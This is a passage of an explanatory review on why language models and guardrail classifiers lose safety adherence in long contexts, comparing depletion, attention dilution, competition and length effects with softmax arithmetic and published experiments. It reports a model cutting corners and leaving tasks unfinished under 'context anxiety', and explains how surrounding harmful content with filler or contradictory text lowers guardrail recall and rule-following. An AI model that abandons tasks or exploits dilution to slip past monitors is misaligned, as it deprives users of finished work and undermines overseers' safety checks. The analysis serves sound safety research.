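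In a related test, the model's replies showed almost no frustration after one neutral turn, although it still reported raised negative feelings on a questionnaire. Its tone seems to recover quickly, but the experiment does not show whether a neutral turn would also have restored rule-following, because the chance to misbehave came straight after the rejections.

Jhaveri and colleagues also gave five retrained versions of the model the same conversations, token for token, and all five misbehaved less than the original. Because the text was identical, the difference must come from the weights, so how a model reacts to a history of failure depends partly on its training. But most of the improvement also appeared after neutral histories, and only two of the five versions clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused.

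These rejections were failures, but the resource account is about restraint, so a control condition in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) is more relevant. Nine commercial models received a request designed to be refused, then a milder request on an unrelated topic, which asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Compared with compliance when the opinion was requested without the first request, compliance rose in two models (by 16.8 and 10.7 percentage points), did not clearly change in two, and fell in five (by 11.8 to 30.5 points).

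The two increases in compliance are what depletion predicts. They are also increases relative to the neutral comparison, since answering a harmless question first lowered compliance on all nine models. But the opening request was extreme, so the milder one may have looked reasonable by comparison. The five decreases are evidence against the idea that every refusal drains a limited store, though part of the decrease may come from having any earlier exchange, since the harmless question also lowered compliance.

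Other work that Jordan cites suggests that refusals make later refusals more likely. In one set of multi-turn tests, attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time, but only 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. Those first refusals weren't randomly assigned, however, and may have occurred mainly in conversations with the most blatant requests. A separate experiment provides better evidence of a causal effect: when researchers inserted made-up refusals into the context, attacks succeeded less often.

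### When a model acts as if space is running out

The clearest case of a model behaving as if a resource were running low involves context space. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI company Cognition had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it seemed to expect to run out of space, even with plenty left. Engineers call this "context anxiety". It resembles the conservation version of the strength model, in which people hold back long before the resource runs out. Context space is a real resource, but the model's behaviour followed its estimate of how much was left, not the actual amount.

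Anthropic tried compaction, which shortened the context but was not enough to fix the behaviour. If a shortage of space had been the direct cause, compaction should have worked. Resets, in which a fresh agent starts with an empty context and a handoff note, did work. They became unnecessary with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which the behaviour had largely disappeared. This suggests that the behaviour is a habit that training can instil or remove. However, it concerns effort on long coding tasks, and there is no evidence here that Sonnet 4.5 became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

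Whether such a habit counts as functional depletion depends on what "functional" requires. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) examines the claim that Claude has functional emotions by asking what it would take for them to serve the same functions as human emotions. The proposed function of depletion is to save effort for later. A model that refuses less after many refusals saves no effort, so it would be imitating the symptom of depletion without serving its function.

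*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also requires evidence that a system has an emotional state of its own to track the system's "own operational history", beyond what human emotion concepts in its training data can explain. This is hard to show for a transformer, because it has access to its history only as text, and an invented history would have the same effect as a real one. Whether the state is the model's own matters less for safety. A model that starts complying because its context resembles the story of a tired person is still unsafe. The remedy would be to change the text or the training, since rest would do nothing.

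### Models with a fixed-size memory

Some language models do have a store that can fill up. Recurrent networks and state-space models, such as Mamba, read text one token at a time and compress everything so far into a state of fixed size:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Here hₜ is the state after token t, and it is all the model keeps of the earlier text. A state of n numbers with b bits each can hold at most n × b bits, however long the text. A transformer's stored results grow with the text instead. In a long enough conversation, a recurrent model has to lose some detail, which could include a safety rule from the beginning.

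A recurrent model's state is the nearest thing to a finite resource in a language model, but its capacity is for information, and refusals take up no special share of it. A list of a hundred unfamiliar names would probably use more of that capacity than a hundred nearly identical refusals, which are easy to compress. Repeating a lost rule restores it, whereas rest does not. A recurrent model could learn to keep safety rules and discard other things, so that long texts would damage its memory for names well before they affected its refusals. Many recent models combine recurrent layers with attention, so the limit applies to only part of their computation.

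### The rival explanations

Five other explanations don't need a store of restraint. One is attention dilution, in which a passage receives a smaller share of attention as other tokens are added. A safety rule at the start of a long context may get too small a share to affect the answer, and the content of the added text makes no difference.

If competition is the explanation, the effect depends on what the added text says. A passage loses attention because other text resembles or contradicts it, so a single sentence telling the model to ignore the rule could weaken adherence more than an unrelated novel would. Earlier refusals should usually help, since they are consistent with the rule and give the model a pattern to continue.

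A simpler explanation is deletion, in which the software removes the rule from the context, usually by compaction. Anthropic notes that it is hard to predict which tokens later turns will need. Deletion should make adherence drop suddenly when compaction happens. It affects only rules in the context, because refusal habits from training are in the weights.

A reasoning model may also decide early in its chain of thought whether to refuse. Later reasoning would then have little influence, and long chains of thought could be associated with more or fewer refusals depending on how they began. Their length would be a by-product of the decision.

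Finally, long contexts may make a model worse at everything, including safety adherence. It would then overlook a harmful detail for the same reason it overlooks a clause in a contract.

The table compares the predictions. "Earlier refusals" compares a context full of refusals with neutral filler of the same length. A reminder repeats the rule just before the request. A break is a few turns of light, unrelated conversation, with the earlier text left in place. The control task is harmless and about as difficult as judging the request.

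| Explanation | Neutral filler | Earlier refusals | Reminder | Break | Harmless control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional depletion | Little decline | Weaker refusal | Little or brief improvement | Recovery | Unaffected, or worse if the model acts tired in general |
| Dilution | Decline that grows with length | No difference | Recovery | Slight further decline | Unaffected if its instructions are recent |
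| Competition | Little decline | Usually stronger refusal | Improvement, partial if conflicting text remains | Little change | Unaffected |
| Deletion | No decline until the rule is cut | No difference | Recovery | No change | Unaffected if it doesn't need the deleted text |
| Early decision | Little change unless it alters how the reasoning starts | Stronger refusal if the reasoning starts by echoing them | Works only before the decision | Little change | Unaffected |
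| General loss of ability | Decline | No difference | Little change | No recovery | Worse |

Only functional depletion predicts both that earlier refusals weaken safety adherence more than filler of the same length and that light conversation then restores it. Either result alone would be weaker evidence because it could have another cause. For example, earlier refusals might contain details of the harmful requests, and a friendly chat might change the tone of the conversation. A reminder would do little to distinguish between the rival explanations, since it should help under dilution, competition and deletion.

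Several explanations can be true of the same model. After three hours, a coding agent might lose its safety rules to compaction and might also have become worse at spotting harmful requests.

### The Fatigue Index

One recent measure seems to show that language models do get tired. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, define cognitive fatigue as a gradual loss of coherence and reliability while a model writes. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals at each token:

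FIₜ = 0.40 · (1 − Aₜ) + 0.35 · e(Eₜ) + 0.25 · d(Dₜ).

Aₜ is the share of attention in the model's last layer that goes to the start of the prompt, up to 64 tokens. Eₜ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is higher when the model is less certain of the next token. Dₜ is drift, the distance between the current internal state and the state at the end of the prompt. The functions e and d convert entropy and drift into penalties between 0 and 1, with no penalty for entropy inside a "healthy band". The index therefore runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more fatigue.

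An index defined this way will rise in almost any long output, because drift starts at zero and can only go up from there, and the prompt's share of attention tends to fall as the model's own words accumulate. If that share drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the index rises by 0.16 even if the writing is perfect. In the main tests, the index rose sharply within the first five tokens (about four words), which seems too early for fatigue, and then climbed slowly towards 0.94.

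The effect of input length also fits dilution better than depletion. With prompts of 1,446 tokens, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the first step, before the model had generated any text that could deplete it. With 192 tokens, it was much higher. Dilution accounts for part of this difference, because if a model spread its attention evenly, the first 64 tokens would receive a third of it in the short prompt and about 4% in the long one. Marwah and colleagues themselves list dilution as one of the mechanisms behind fatigue.

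Falling attention can't show that fatigue exists, because it is part of the definition of fatigue. The index needs to predict some failure that is not already built into it. For this, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.95 in its abstract and 0.976 in its detailed results. AUROC is the probability that the index ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An output counted as a failure if it was among the most repetitive quarter, so these scores don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The outputs were answers to ordinary questions, at most 120 tokens long. The main tests used OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022 without the safety training of a modern chatbot.

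Entropy alone scored 0.954, nearly as high as the whole index, but a model stuck in a loop assigns a high probability to its next word, so low entropy and repetition are partly the same thing, as Marwah and colleagues acknowledge. Attention has the largest weight in the index, yet alone it scored 0.307, which is worse than chance. Outputs with less attention to the prompt were usually less repetitive, the opposite of what the index assumes. They defend the weight by arguing that attention reflects instruction-following better than repetition does, which is reasonable, but they did not test instruction-following.

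It is also unclear where the healthy band lies. *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier demonstration, used the same index weights but a band from 1.5 to 3.0, while the later paper used 3.8 to 5.0. An entropy of 2.5 is healthy by the earlier standard but adds 0.12 to the index by the later one. The two studies used different models, and the band may need adjusting for each. But the later paper also compared nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the average entropy of all nine was below its lower limit of 3.8.

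*Chatsparent* also tested some remedies. On a single question, reinserting the prompt lowered the average index from 0.36 to 0.32, and regular pauses for a one-line "focus check" lowered it to 0.31. But reinserting the prompt tends to raise attention to it, which lowers the index by definition, whether or not the answer improves.

Marwah and colleagues call fatigue an analogy and warn against treating the index as a measure of safety. The one result that involves refusal supports their warning, because it shows that a model can look exhausted on this measure when it refuses too much. Llama 2 13B Chat had by far the lowest entropy of the nine models because it kept giving stock refusals, which they call "safety fatigue".

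## How attention to a passage shrinks: dilution and competition

The fall in attention to the prompt that the Fatigue Index measures follows from how softmax divides attention. The same formula shows how much unrelated text it takes to dilute a safety rule, and how much less text is needed when that text competes with the rule.

### The softmax formula

Each attention head works by comparing lists of numbers. The current token supplies one list, called the query, and every token in the context supplies another, called a key. The head multiplies the query and a key entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the total. The result is that token's score, s, which is high when the key matches the query. Softmax then converts the scores into shares:

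aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)],

where aᵢ is the share of token i, n is the number of tokens, and exp(s) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power s. Only the differences between scores matter. A token that scores 5 points above another gets exp(5), or about 148, times as much attention.

Suppose that every score lies between a minimum m and a maximum M. The top of the fraction is then at most exp(M). The bottom is a sum of n terms, each at least exp(m), so it is at least n · exp(m). Dividing one by the other gives an upper limit on any token's share:

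aᵢ ≤ exp(M − m) / n.

Swapping m and M gives a lower limit of exp(m − M) / n. If the range of scores stays the same while the text becomes ten times longer, both limits fall to a tenth, so each token's share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

As an example, take a safety rule of 50 tokens, each scoring 5 points above every token of the surrounding filler. With n tokens of filler, the rule's total share is

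50 · exp(5) / [50 · exp(5) + n] ≈ 7,421 / (7,421 + n).

The last column of the table gives the score gap that would keep the share at 88%.

| Filler tokens | Rule's share with a gap of 5 | Gap needed to keep 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 43% | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | 7% | 9.6 |

The required gap grows with the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in filler adds about 2.3 points. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a general version for a single token in a text of T tokens. The token is certain to receive a share of at least 1 − ε if it outscores every other token by

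log[(T − 1)(1 − ε) / ε].

To guarantee 90% of the attention in a text of 100,000 tokens, the gap has to be about 13.7 points.

The same arithmetic explains competition. Suppose the context contains the 50-token rule, 1,000 tokens of filler and another 50 tokens that score as high as the rule, perhaps because they state a different rule on the same subject. The added 50 tokens cut the original rule's share of attention from 88% to 47%. Cutting it that much with neutral filler would take about 7,400 extra tokens.

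### The dispersion lemma

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this spreading of attention "dispersion". Their lemma adds a temperature, θ, which divides every score before softmax. If θ is above zero and the scores stay within a fixed range of width δ, each of the n tokens gets a share between exp(−δ/θ)/n and exp(δ/θ)/n.

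The lemma assumes that the attention scores have upper and lower limits. A second result shows that they do in a standard transformer if the vocabulary is finite, the layers compute continuous functions, each head uses softmax over the whole context, and the temperature is above zero. The model's weights then set limits on the scores that hold however long the text is. As a result, for any share of attention above zero, there is a context length beyond which no single token can receive that share.

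That may be far longer than any text in use. By the lemma, every token's share is below ε once n exceeds exp(δ/θ)/ε. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to Google's small model Gemma 2B and found that the range of scores in its heads averaged 5.69 points, with a minimum of 2.28 and a maximum of 14.78. At a temperature of 1, a head with the average range cannot give any token more than 1% of its attention once the text passes about 30,000 tokens. For the head with the widest range, this limit is guaranteed only past about 262 million tokens. We therefore learn little from the lemma about the sharpest heads, which are the most likely to find a safety rule in a long document.

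The range of scores can also widen as a text grows, because a longer text has more chances to produce extreme scores. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) note in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that if scores vary at random along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, their expected range across n tokens is about 2σ√(2 log n), which would grow by 29% between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. This doesn't help a safety rule, since the new high scores belong to filler tokens that match the query by accident.

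To observe dispersion, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Adjusting the temperature to sharpen attention raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%. The added items were all candidates for the largest, so the task mixed dilution with competition. Unlike this network, language models have many heads and train on much longer inputs.

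Dispersion comes from applying softmax over the whole context, and other designs can avoid it. For example, a head that attends only to the nearest few thousand tokens divides its attention among a fixed number of tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a share of exactly zero, so adding such a token does not reduce the others' shares. One version, trained on sequences of 64 tokens, still scored 95.3% on a synthetic memory task at 65,000 tokens.

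### How much attention an instruction needs

A small share of attention may be enough for a model to follow a rule, but the model must keep attending to the rule as it writes. A transformer passes information from one token to a later one through attention, and each step uses up a layer, so it cannot relay an internal state from token to token for thousands of tokens. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) propose in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* that a model instead keeps attending to the task description, compares it with the text so far and computes what remains to be done.

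They tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from Alibaba, with tasks of two to four steps. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represented the next step before the model began to write it. Copying that output into the model while it worked on a program in another language usually made it carry out the same step. Changing what these heads read from the task description halfway through a step could redirect the model to a different one.

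A few heads are evidently enough for the model to read the description of the next step, and other heads can replace them. When the researchers blocked about 93% of the heads in the upper layers from reading the description, leaving access only to the 122, the model could still mostly implement the step. Blocking only the 122 also did little harm, and performance fell sharply only when they blocked a wider set of 250.

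If safety rules work the same way, the average share of attention on a rule is a poor guide to whether the model will follow it. The rule could lose most of its attention in most heads and still control the answer through a few others. But a coding step is the next thing the model has to do, whereas a safety rule may not matter until a request hours later. Heads that track the current task might not track such a rule.

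Dilution can also affect refusal habits that come from training rather than from a passage in the context, because it can reduce the model's attention to the harmful request itself. This may be why some guardrails miss more harmful content when harmless text surrounds it.

### Attention to the system prompt across turns

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that simple dilution does not predict. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might require answers in French and the other a joyful tone. In Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B, adherence to the prompt declined noticeably within eight rounds.

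To look for a cause, they generated 12 conversations with the smaller LLaMA2-7B and tracked how much attention one of its heads gave to the system prompt. The prompt's share of attention stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, the share would have declined smoothly as 1/n, regardless of who wrote the text.

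Part of the drop may be an artefact of measurement timing. The graph has no values for the other chatbot's turns, so a smooth decline during them would look like a sudden fall. The flat stretches are harder to reconcile with simple dilution, since each reply adds tokens that should take attention from the prompt.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They prove that, in a simplified transformer, if the internal states for the system prompt point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone, then the states for text the model generates stay in or close to that cone. The states for a user's text can point in other directions and widen the cone, so the system prompt occupies a smaller part of it. The proof leaves out some of a transformer's main components, and it describes the cone's shape but not how tokens are distributed inside it.

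A further difficulty is that the "user" in these conversations was a copy of the same chatbot with a different system prompt. Since the same model wrote both sides, something other than authorship must distinguish a reply from a user's message, perhaps the other copy's instruction, the user role or the formatting between turns.

*MARS-Bench* (2025), a test based on sports commentary, gives some evidence that a conversation's formatting can draw attention away from its content. Most models did worse when the same content was spread over several turns instead of presented in one, although the best, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not. The special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends absorbed a notable portion of the attention, and each additional turn adds more of them, regardless of what it contains.

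Competition may also have played a part in the chatbot conversations. Over several rounds, the chatbot under test drifted from its own instruction and began to follow its partner's, which it could pick up only from the partner's replies. Dilution alone does not explain this. But the partner's instruction was not the whole cause, because Li and colleagues also tested partners with no instruction and ruled out that instruction as the source of the drift.

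These measurements show only that attention and adherence fell together, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the comparison involves two different model sizes. Their remedy is closer to a causal test. It raises the system prompt's total share of attention, π, to the power k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. In LLaMA2-chat-70B, this improved adherence to the system prompt but somewhat lowered performance on a general knowledge test. Extra attention can therefore make a model follow an instruction more closely, but this does not prove that the earlier drop in adherence was caused by lost attention.

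### A model's own reasoning and other people's text

A chain of thought is a long stretch of the model's own writing within one turn. If attention to the system prompt stays flat during such stretches, 10,000 tokens of reasoning should take much less attention from a safety rule than 10,000 tokens of a user's documents. Input length would then be a bigger problem than reasoning length. But one head of a 2023 model that did not write long chains of thought is weak evidence for this, and later work suggests the opposite.

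*Rhea* (2025), a study of long conversations, lists a model's own redundant output as one cause of decline, because it can overwhelm the user's instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) compared answers with and without a chain of thought and tracked attention to the words that stated a constraint, such as a required format. When reasoning made the model less obedient, the model generally paid less attention to those words while writing the answer. The attention measurements came from a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They also don't show whether the drop in attention came first, since reasoning that has lost track of a constraint would naturally lead to an answer that pays little attention to it.

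*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that longer chains of thought could reduce instruction-following. It suggests that a longer chain puts more distance between the instruction and the answer, so the model is more likely to overlook the instruction. In one experiment, the researchers trained copies of a small reasoning model with response limits ranging from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and rewarded only correct final answers. Training that favoured longer chains harmed instruction-following. But the training also changed the model's weights, and because it didn't reward following instructions, the model may simply have learned to give instructions less priority.

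Reasoning can also restore attention to a rule by restating it. Bansal and colleagues prove that, within one attention layer, a reasoning token can carry information from a distant passage only in proportion to the attention it gives that passage. More reasoning will not recover a rule unless some token in the chain of thought retrieves it. Once one does, the model can restate the rule, which gives later tokens a nearby copy. GPT-OSS-20B, which learned in training to recall safety policies in its chain of thought, may benefit from this. The content of a chain of thought could therefore matter more than its length.

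Bansal and colleagues also tested whether extra reasoning helps in practice. They hid one bug in a body of code, or one error in a log of bank transactions, and asked Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to find it. Accuracy fell sharply as the code or log grew longer. Reasoning improved accuracy on short texts but made little difference on the longest. The added code and transactions resembled the material the model had to search, so competition could explain much of the decline.

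Their alternative was to briefly train the part of the model that produces queries on the text at hand, an exception to the rule that weights stay fixed while a model answers. Scores for Qwen3-4B rose by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two collections of long-text tasks. Since the keys for the original text did not change, the improvement suggests that the model had been searching its context badly.

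### Whether length alone does harm

All these accounts concern attention that a passage loses to other text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reported that long inputs hurt performance even when no attention is lost. They split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into evidence and a question, then put up to about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant material between the two.

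When the filler was essays, models could usually still recite the problem. With 30,000 tokens of added text, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Mistral-7B, another small open model, fell from 70.6% to 35.5% accuracy on school mathematics with 26,250 added tokens. So a model may find a passage and still use it badly.

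The essays could have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% at 30,000 tokens for both models on every task. It also fell when they put the blank space before the whole problem, which kept the evidence and the question together.

The strictest version of the experiment masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The filler still counted towards position, so the question remained 30,000 places away from the evidence. Softmax divided attention among the same tokens as in the short version, so the filler could not dilute it. Yet Llama's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on general knowledge and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming.

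On this evidence, dilution cannot be the only reason that models do badly with long inputs. Du and colleagues link the drop in performance to position, because models see some distances between tokens much less often than others in training. Blank space harmed larger commercial models less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics and 1 in general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 in mathematics. The paper gives identical results for Claude on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error, so Claude's figures are hard to interpret.

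To remedy this, they had the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. Mistral's mathematics score at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Writing out a safety rule and the request it applies to might help in the same way, but only if the model recognises that both are relevant.

### The case for competition

Liu argued in a November 2026 reply, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, that masking is a poor test of length. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code at the end. The sentence stayed in the same place while the surrounding text varied between neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same filler masked, and statements in the hidden sentence's format about the codes of the river and other things.

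The main results at the longest lengths come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, it was right 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible and 48% to 54% of the time when it was masked. With competing statements, it was right 11% to 21% of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the typical case at 32,000 tokens with number filler, the probability of the correct code fell by 0.4% when the filler was visible. It fell to about a third of its original value when the filler was masked, and to less than a hundredth with competing statements.

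The comparison between visible and masked filler is the most useful part. Both put the same distance between the sentence and the question, and visible filler also takes attention, so it should do at least as much harm as masked filler, but it did almost none. Liu concludes that masking does its own damage by creating long, empty gaps in position, which models never encounter in training. The masked results of Du and colleagues therefore can't be read as the effect of length.

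The dispersion lemma is compatible with neutral filler doing no harm at 32,000 tokens. At that length, ten tokens of evidence need to score about 7.5 points above the filler around them to keep 35% of a head's attention. In Gemma 2B, the scores of the head with the widest range spanned nearly twice that. Dilution would still set in eventually, at a length that depends on how sharply the head separates evidence from filler.

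Almost all the drop in accuracy came from competing statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models Liu tested were right 97% to 100% of the time when the text contained no such statement, and 25% to 52% of the time when it contained at least one. Statements about other things, in the same format, made very little difference. The competing texts averaged 0.8 contradictions at 512 tokens and 50.5 at 32,768, so anyone who compared only their lengths would have seen accuracy fall as the text grew, and could have attributed the effect of the contradictions to length.

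However, the contradictory statements also made the task ambiguous, because nothing marked one code as the true one. Some of what looks like a failure of attention is therefore a reasonable response to a text that contradicts itself. With about 50 rivals, a model that picked a code at random would be right about 2% of the time, so even 11% is better than guessing. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single rival in a text of 2,048 tokens cut the probability of the correct code to about a quarter, when an even split between the two would have halved it.

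Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the correct sentence in every trial, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short text. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of that share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance the models lost, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance barely changed until the share fell to about 35%, roughly half its usual level, and then fell quickly. This fits the spare capacity that Sen Sharma and colleagues found.

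This relationship is a correlation, since Liu did not change the attention directly. A contradiction could both draw attention away and confuse later layers, in which case the share of attention would predict failures that it only partly caused. The models in the retrieval test were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and four of the five were tested with neutral filler only at lengths of 4,000 tokens or less. One of those four, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% accuracy with neutral filler at 2,048 tokens.

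Retrieving a code is also easier than solving a problem, so length may still hurt reasoning. On general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text and 53.9% with the same text masked. It scored 36.0% with blank space, so neither blank space nor masking is a neutral filler. Liu did not test visible text beyond 4,096 tokens on these questions. Liu's work therefore does little to explain the large drop in performance that Du and colleagues found with essays, which were ordinary visible text and didn't contradict the problems.

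Safety adherence involves both retrieval and reasoning. Spotting a harmful request that appears word for word in a novel is mostly retrieval, and most of the models that Fu and colleagues tested still did it well in the longest texts. Working out a harmful aim from scattered clues takes reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B usually failed to do this in long texts at low reasoning effort. Competition is most relevant to a rule in the system prompt, because later text can contradict it directly. But the rule's place in the system prompt marks it as the instruction to follow, an advantage that the code of the river lacks.

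## Tests that separate dilution from length in harm detectors

Guardrails are models that label users' prompts and chatbots' replies as safe or unsafe, so that operators can block those flagged as unsafe. They allow a clean test of how length affects the recognition of harm because they don't have to fulfil requests. If a guardrail misses more harm as texts get longer, the cause must lie in how it processes them.

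### The LongGuard experiment

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested guardrails on texts of 256 to 32,768 words. They took harmful and harmless passages from 17 public collections and placed each one in text from English Wikipedia. To keep this filler neutral, they removed any stretch that at least one of several guardrails flagged. Each length had 1,100 harmful passages. They tested 13 models, two of them at two settings, which they count as 15 guardrails.

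Adding filler makes a text longer and also shrinks the harmful passage's share of it. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word text but only 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. A second set of texts separated the two effects by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole length. These texts were just as long but contained no filler to dilute the harm.

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful texts that a guardrail labels unsafe. Average unsafe recall across the 13 models fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with neutral filler and from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the failure and length causes the rest.

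The size of the decline varied widely between models. With neutral filler, WildGuard fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. Three models recovered slightly at the longest lengths, although the paper describes the decline as steady in every case. NVIDIA's NemotronGuardV2, for example, rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768.

Some guardrails also often gave unreadable answers at the longest length. About 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's did not follow the required format. These were counted as wrong, so an unreadable answer to a harmful text became a miss and one to a harmless text became a false alarm. This is a general breakdown rather than a failure to notice harm, but it does not explain the average drop in unsafe recall, which also fell from 75.1% to 23.9% in the nine models whose answers were almost always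 readable.

Guardrails also did better when the harmful passage came at the very beginning or end of the text than when it came in between. For prompts of about 16,000 words, the gap was 31 percentage points. Dilution alone would not produce this gap, because a passage's share of the text is the same wherever it appears.

The filler's topic had a small effect. Recall was about 2 to 4 points higher with Wikipedia text on the same subject as the passage than with random text. If any resemblance to the passage created competition for attention, related text should have lowered recall more than random text did. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the risky subject active in the model.

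Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, separated share from length without repeating anything. They gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. The models found fewer of the harmful sentences when harmless ones were added and the number of harmful ones stayed fixed. They found more of them when the harmful share rose from 5% to 50% at a fixed length. The second comparison is good evidence that share matters independently of length, although a higher share of abuse may also make a model more likely to flag any sentence in the list.

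### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues examined attention inside six guardrails. When the texts became 128 times longer, the harmful passage's share of attention from the token that gives the verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. The share would have fallen much further if the models had spread their attention evenly. The guardrails still gave the harmful passage extra attention, but not enough to offset the added text.

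A guardrail's verdict depends on how strongly it favours one label over the other:

margin = score("unsafe") − score("safe").

The guardrail labels a text "unsafe" if its margin is above zero. With neutral filler, the margins for harmful texts fell in all six models, and in several of them many margins fell below zero. With repetition, attention to the harmful text rose with length, and the margins did not consistently fall.

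Attention, margin and recall could fall together simply because length affects each separately. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after removing the part of each that length predicts. Across 48 combinations of model and length, these were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

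The 0.83 is unsurprising, since the margin determines the verdict. The 0.65 is more informative, but all 48 points come from six models, and the calculation does not control for lasting differences between them. A guardrail with both high attention to harmful text and high margins at every length would raise the correlation without any dilution.

Interventions are better evidence of cause. In texts of about 8,000 words or more, Chen and colleagues hid everything except the harmful passage and the guardrail's fixed instructions, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead, recall fell to 24.0%. This suggests that shortening the text was not enough, but the comparison is weak because the harmful passage was no longer visible, which makes the 24.0% effectively a false alarm rate.

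They also multiplied the attention that the passage received in the 5% of heads that most consistently picked it out. If a is the passage's share in one head and α is the multiplier, the new share is

αa / [1 + (α − 1)a].

With α = 8, a share of 2% becomes 14%. Multipliers of 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. Attention in these heads therefore affects the verdict, but 6.4 points is much less than the 22 gained by hiding the filler. This is possibly because the intervention changed only the attention from the verdict token, and the filler may already have affected the internal states at earlier tokens.

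### What repetition leaves open

If the effects of dilution and length are additive, length accounts for the 17.9 points lost with repetition, and dilution accounts for the other 33 of the 50.9 points lost with neutral filler. This also assumes that repeating a passage does nothing except prevent dilution.

That is unlikely, because repetition also makes harm easier for the guardrail to detect. Even at 256 words, recall was 9.4 points higher with repetition than with filler. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that stating a prompt twice improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. Each token can usually draw only on earlier ones, so repeating a passage lets even the first words of the second copy draw on the whole of the first.

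In a parallel experiment on human hearing, reported in *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, Swets, Shipley and colleagues asked people to listen for a tone in noise. The tone's detectability grew with the square root of the number of hearings when the noise was different each time, but when the noise was identical, repetition could average out only the noise inside the listener, about half of the total. The guardrail experiment used exact copies, so they may have helped less than hundreds of different harmful passages would have.

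If repetition helps, it offsets some of the harm from length, and the true effect of length is larger than 17.9 points. But that estimate could also be too high, because few models have trained on texts that repeat one paragraph 300 times, and such input might cause failures of its own, as blank space and masking seem to. The 42-point gap between the two conditions at the longest length is hard to explain without dilution, but the split of 33 points for dilution and 18 for length is not reliable.

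Liu, by contrast, found that 32,000 tokens of neutral filler barely affected a small model's ability to retrieve a code. The difference may come from the task. Liu's question named the river whose code the model had to find, so the model had a specific name to match. A guardrail has to detect harm of any kind, so a harmful passage probably stands out less from the filler.

### Sensitivity and criterion

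Recall alone cannot show whether a guardrail has become worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones or just has a higher threshold for labelling a text "unsafe". Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this point about people who watch for rare signals, and recommend signal detection theory to separate the two explanations.

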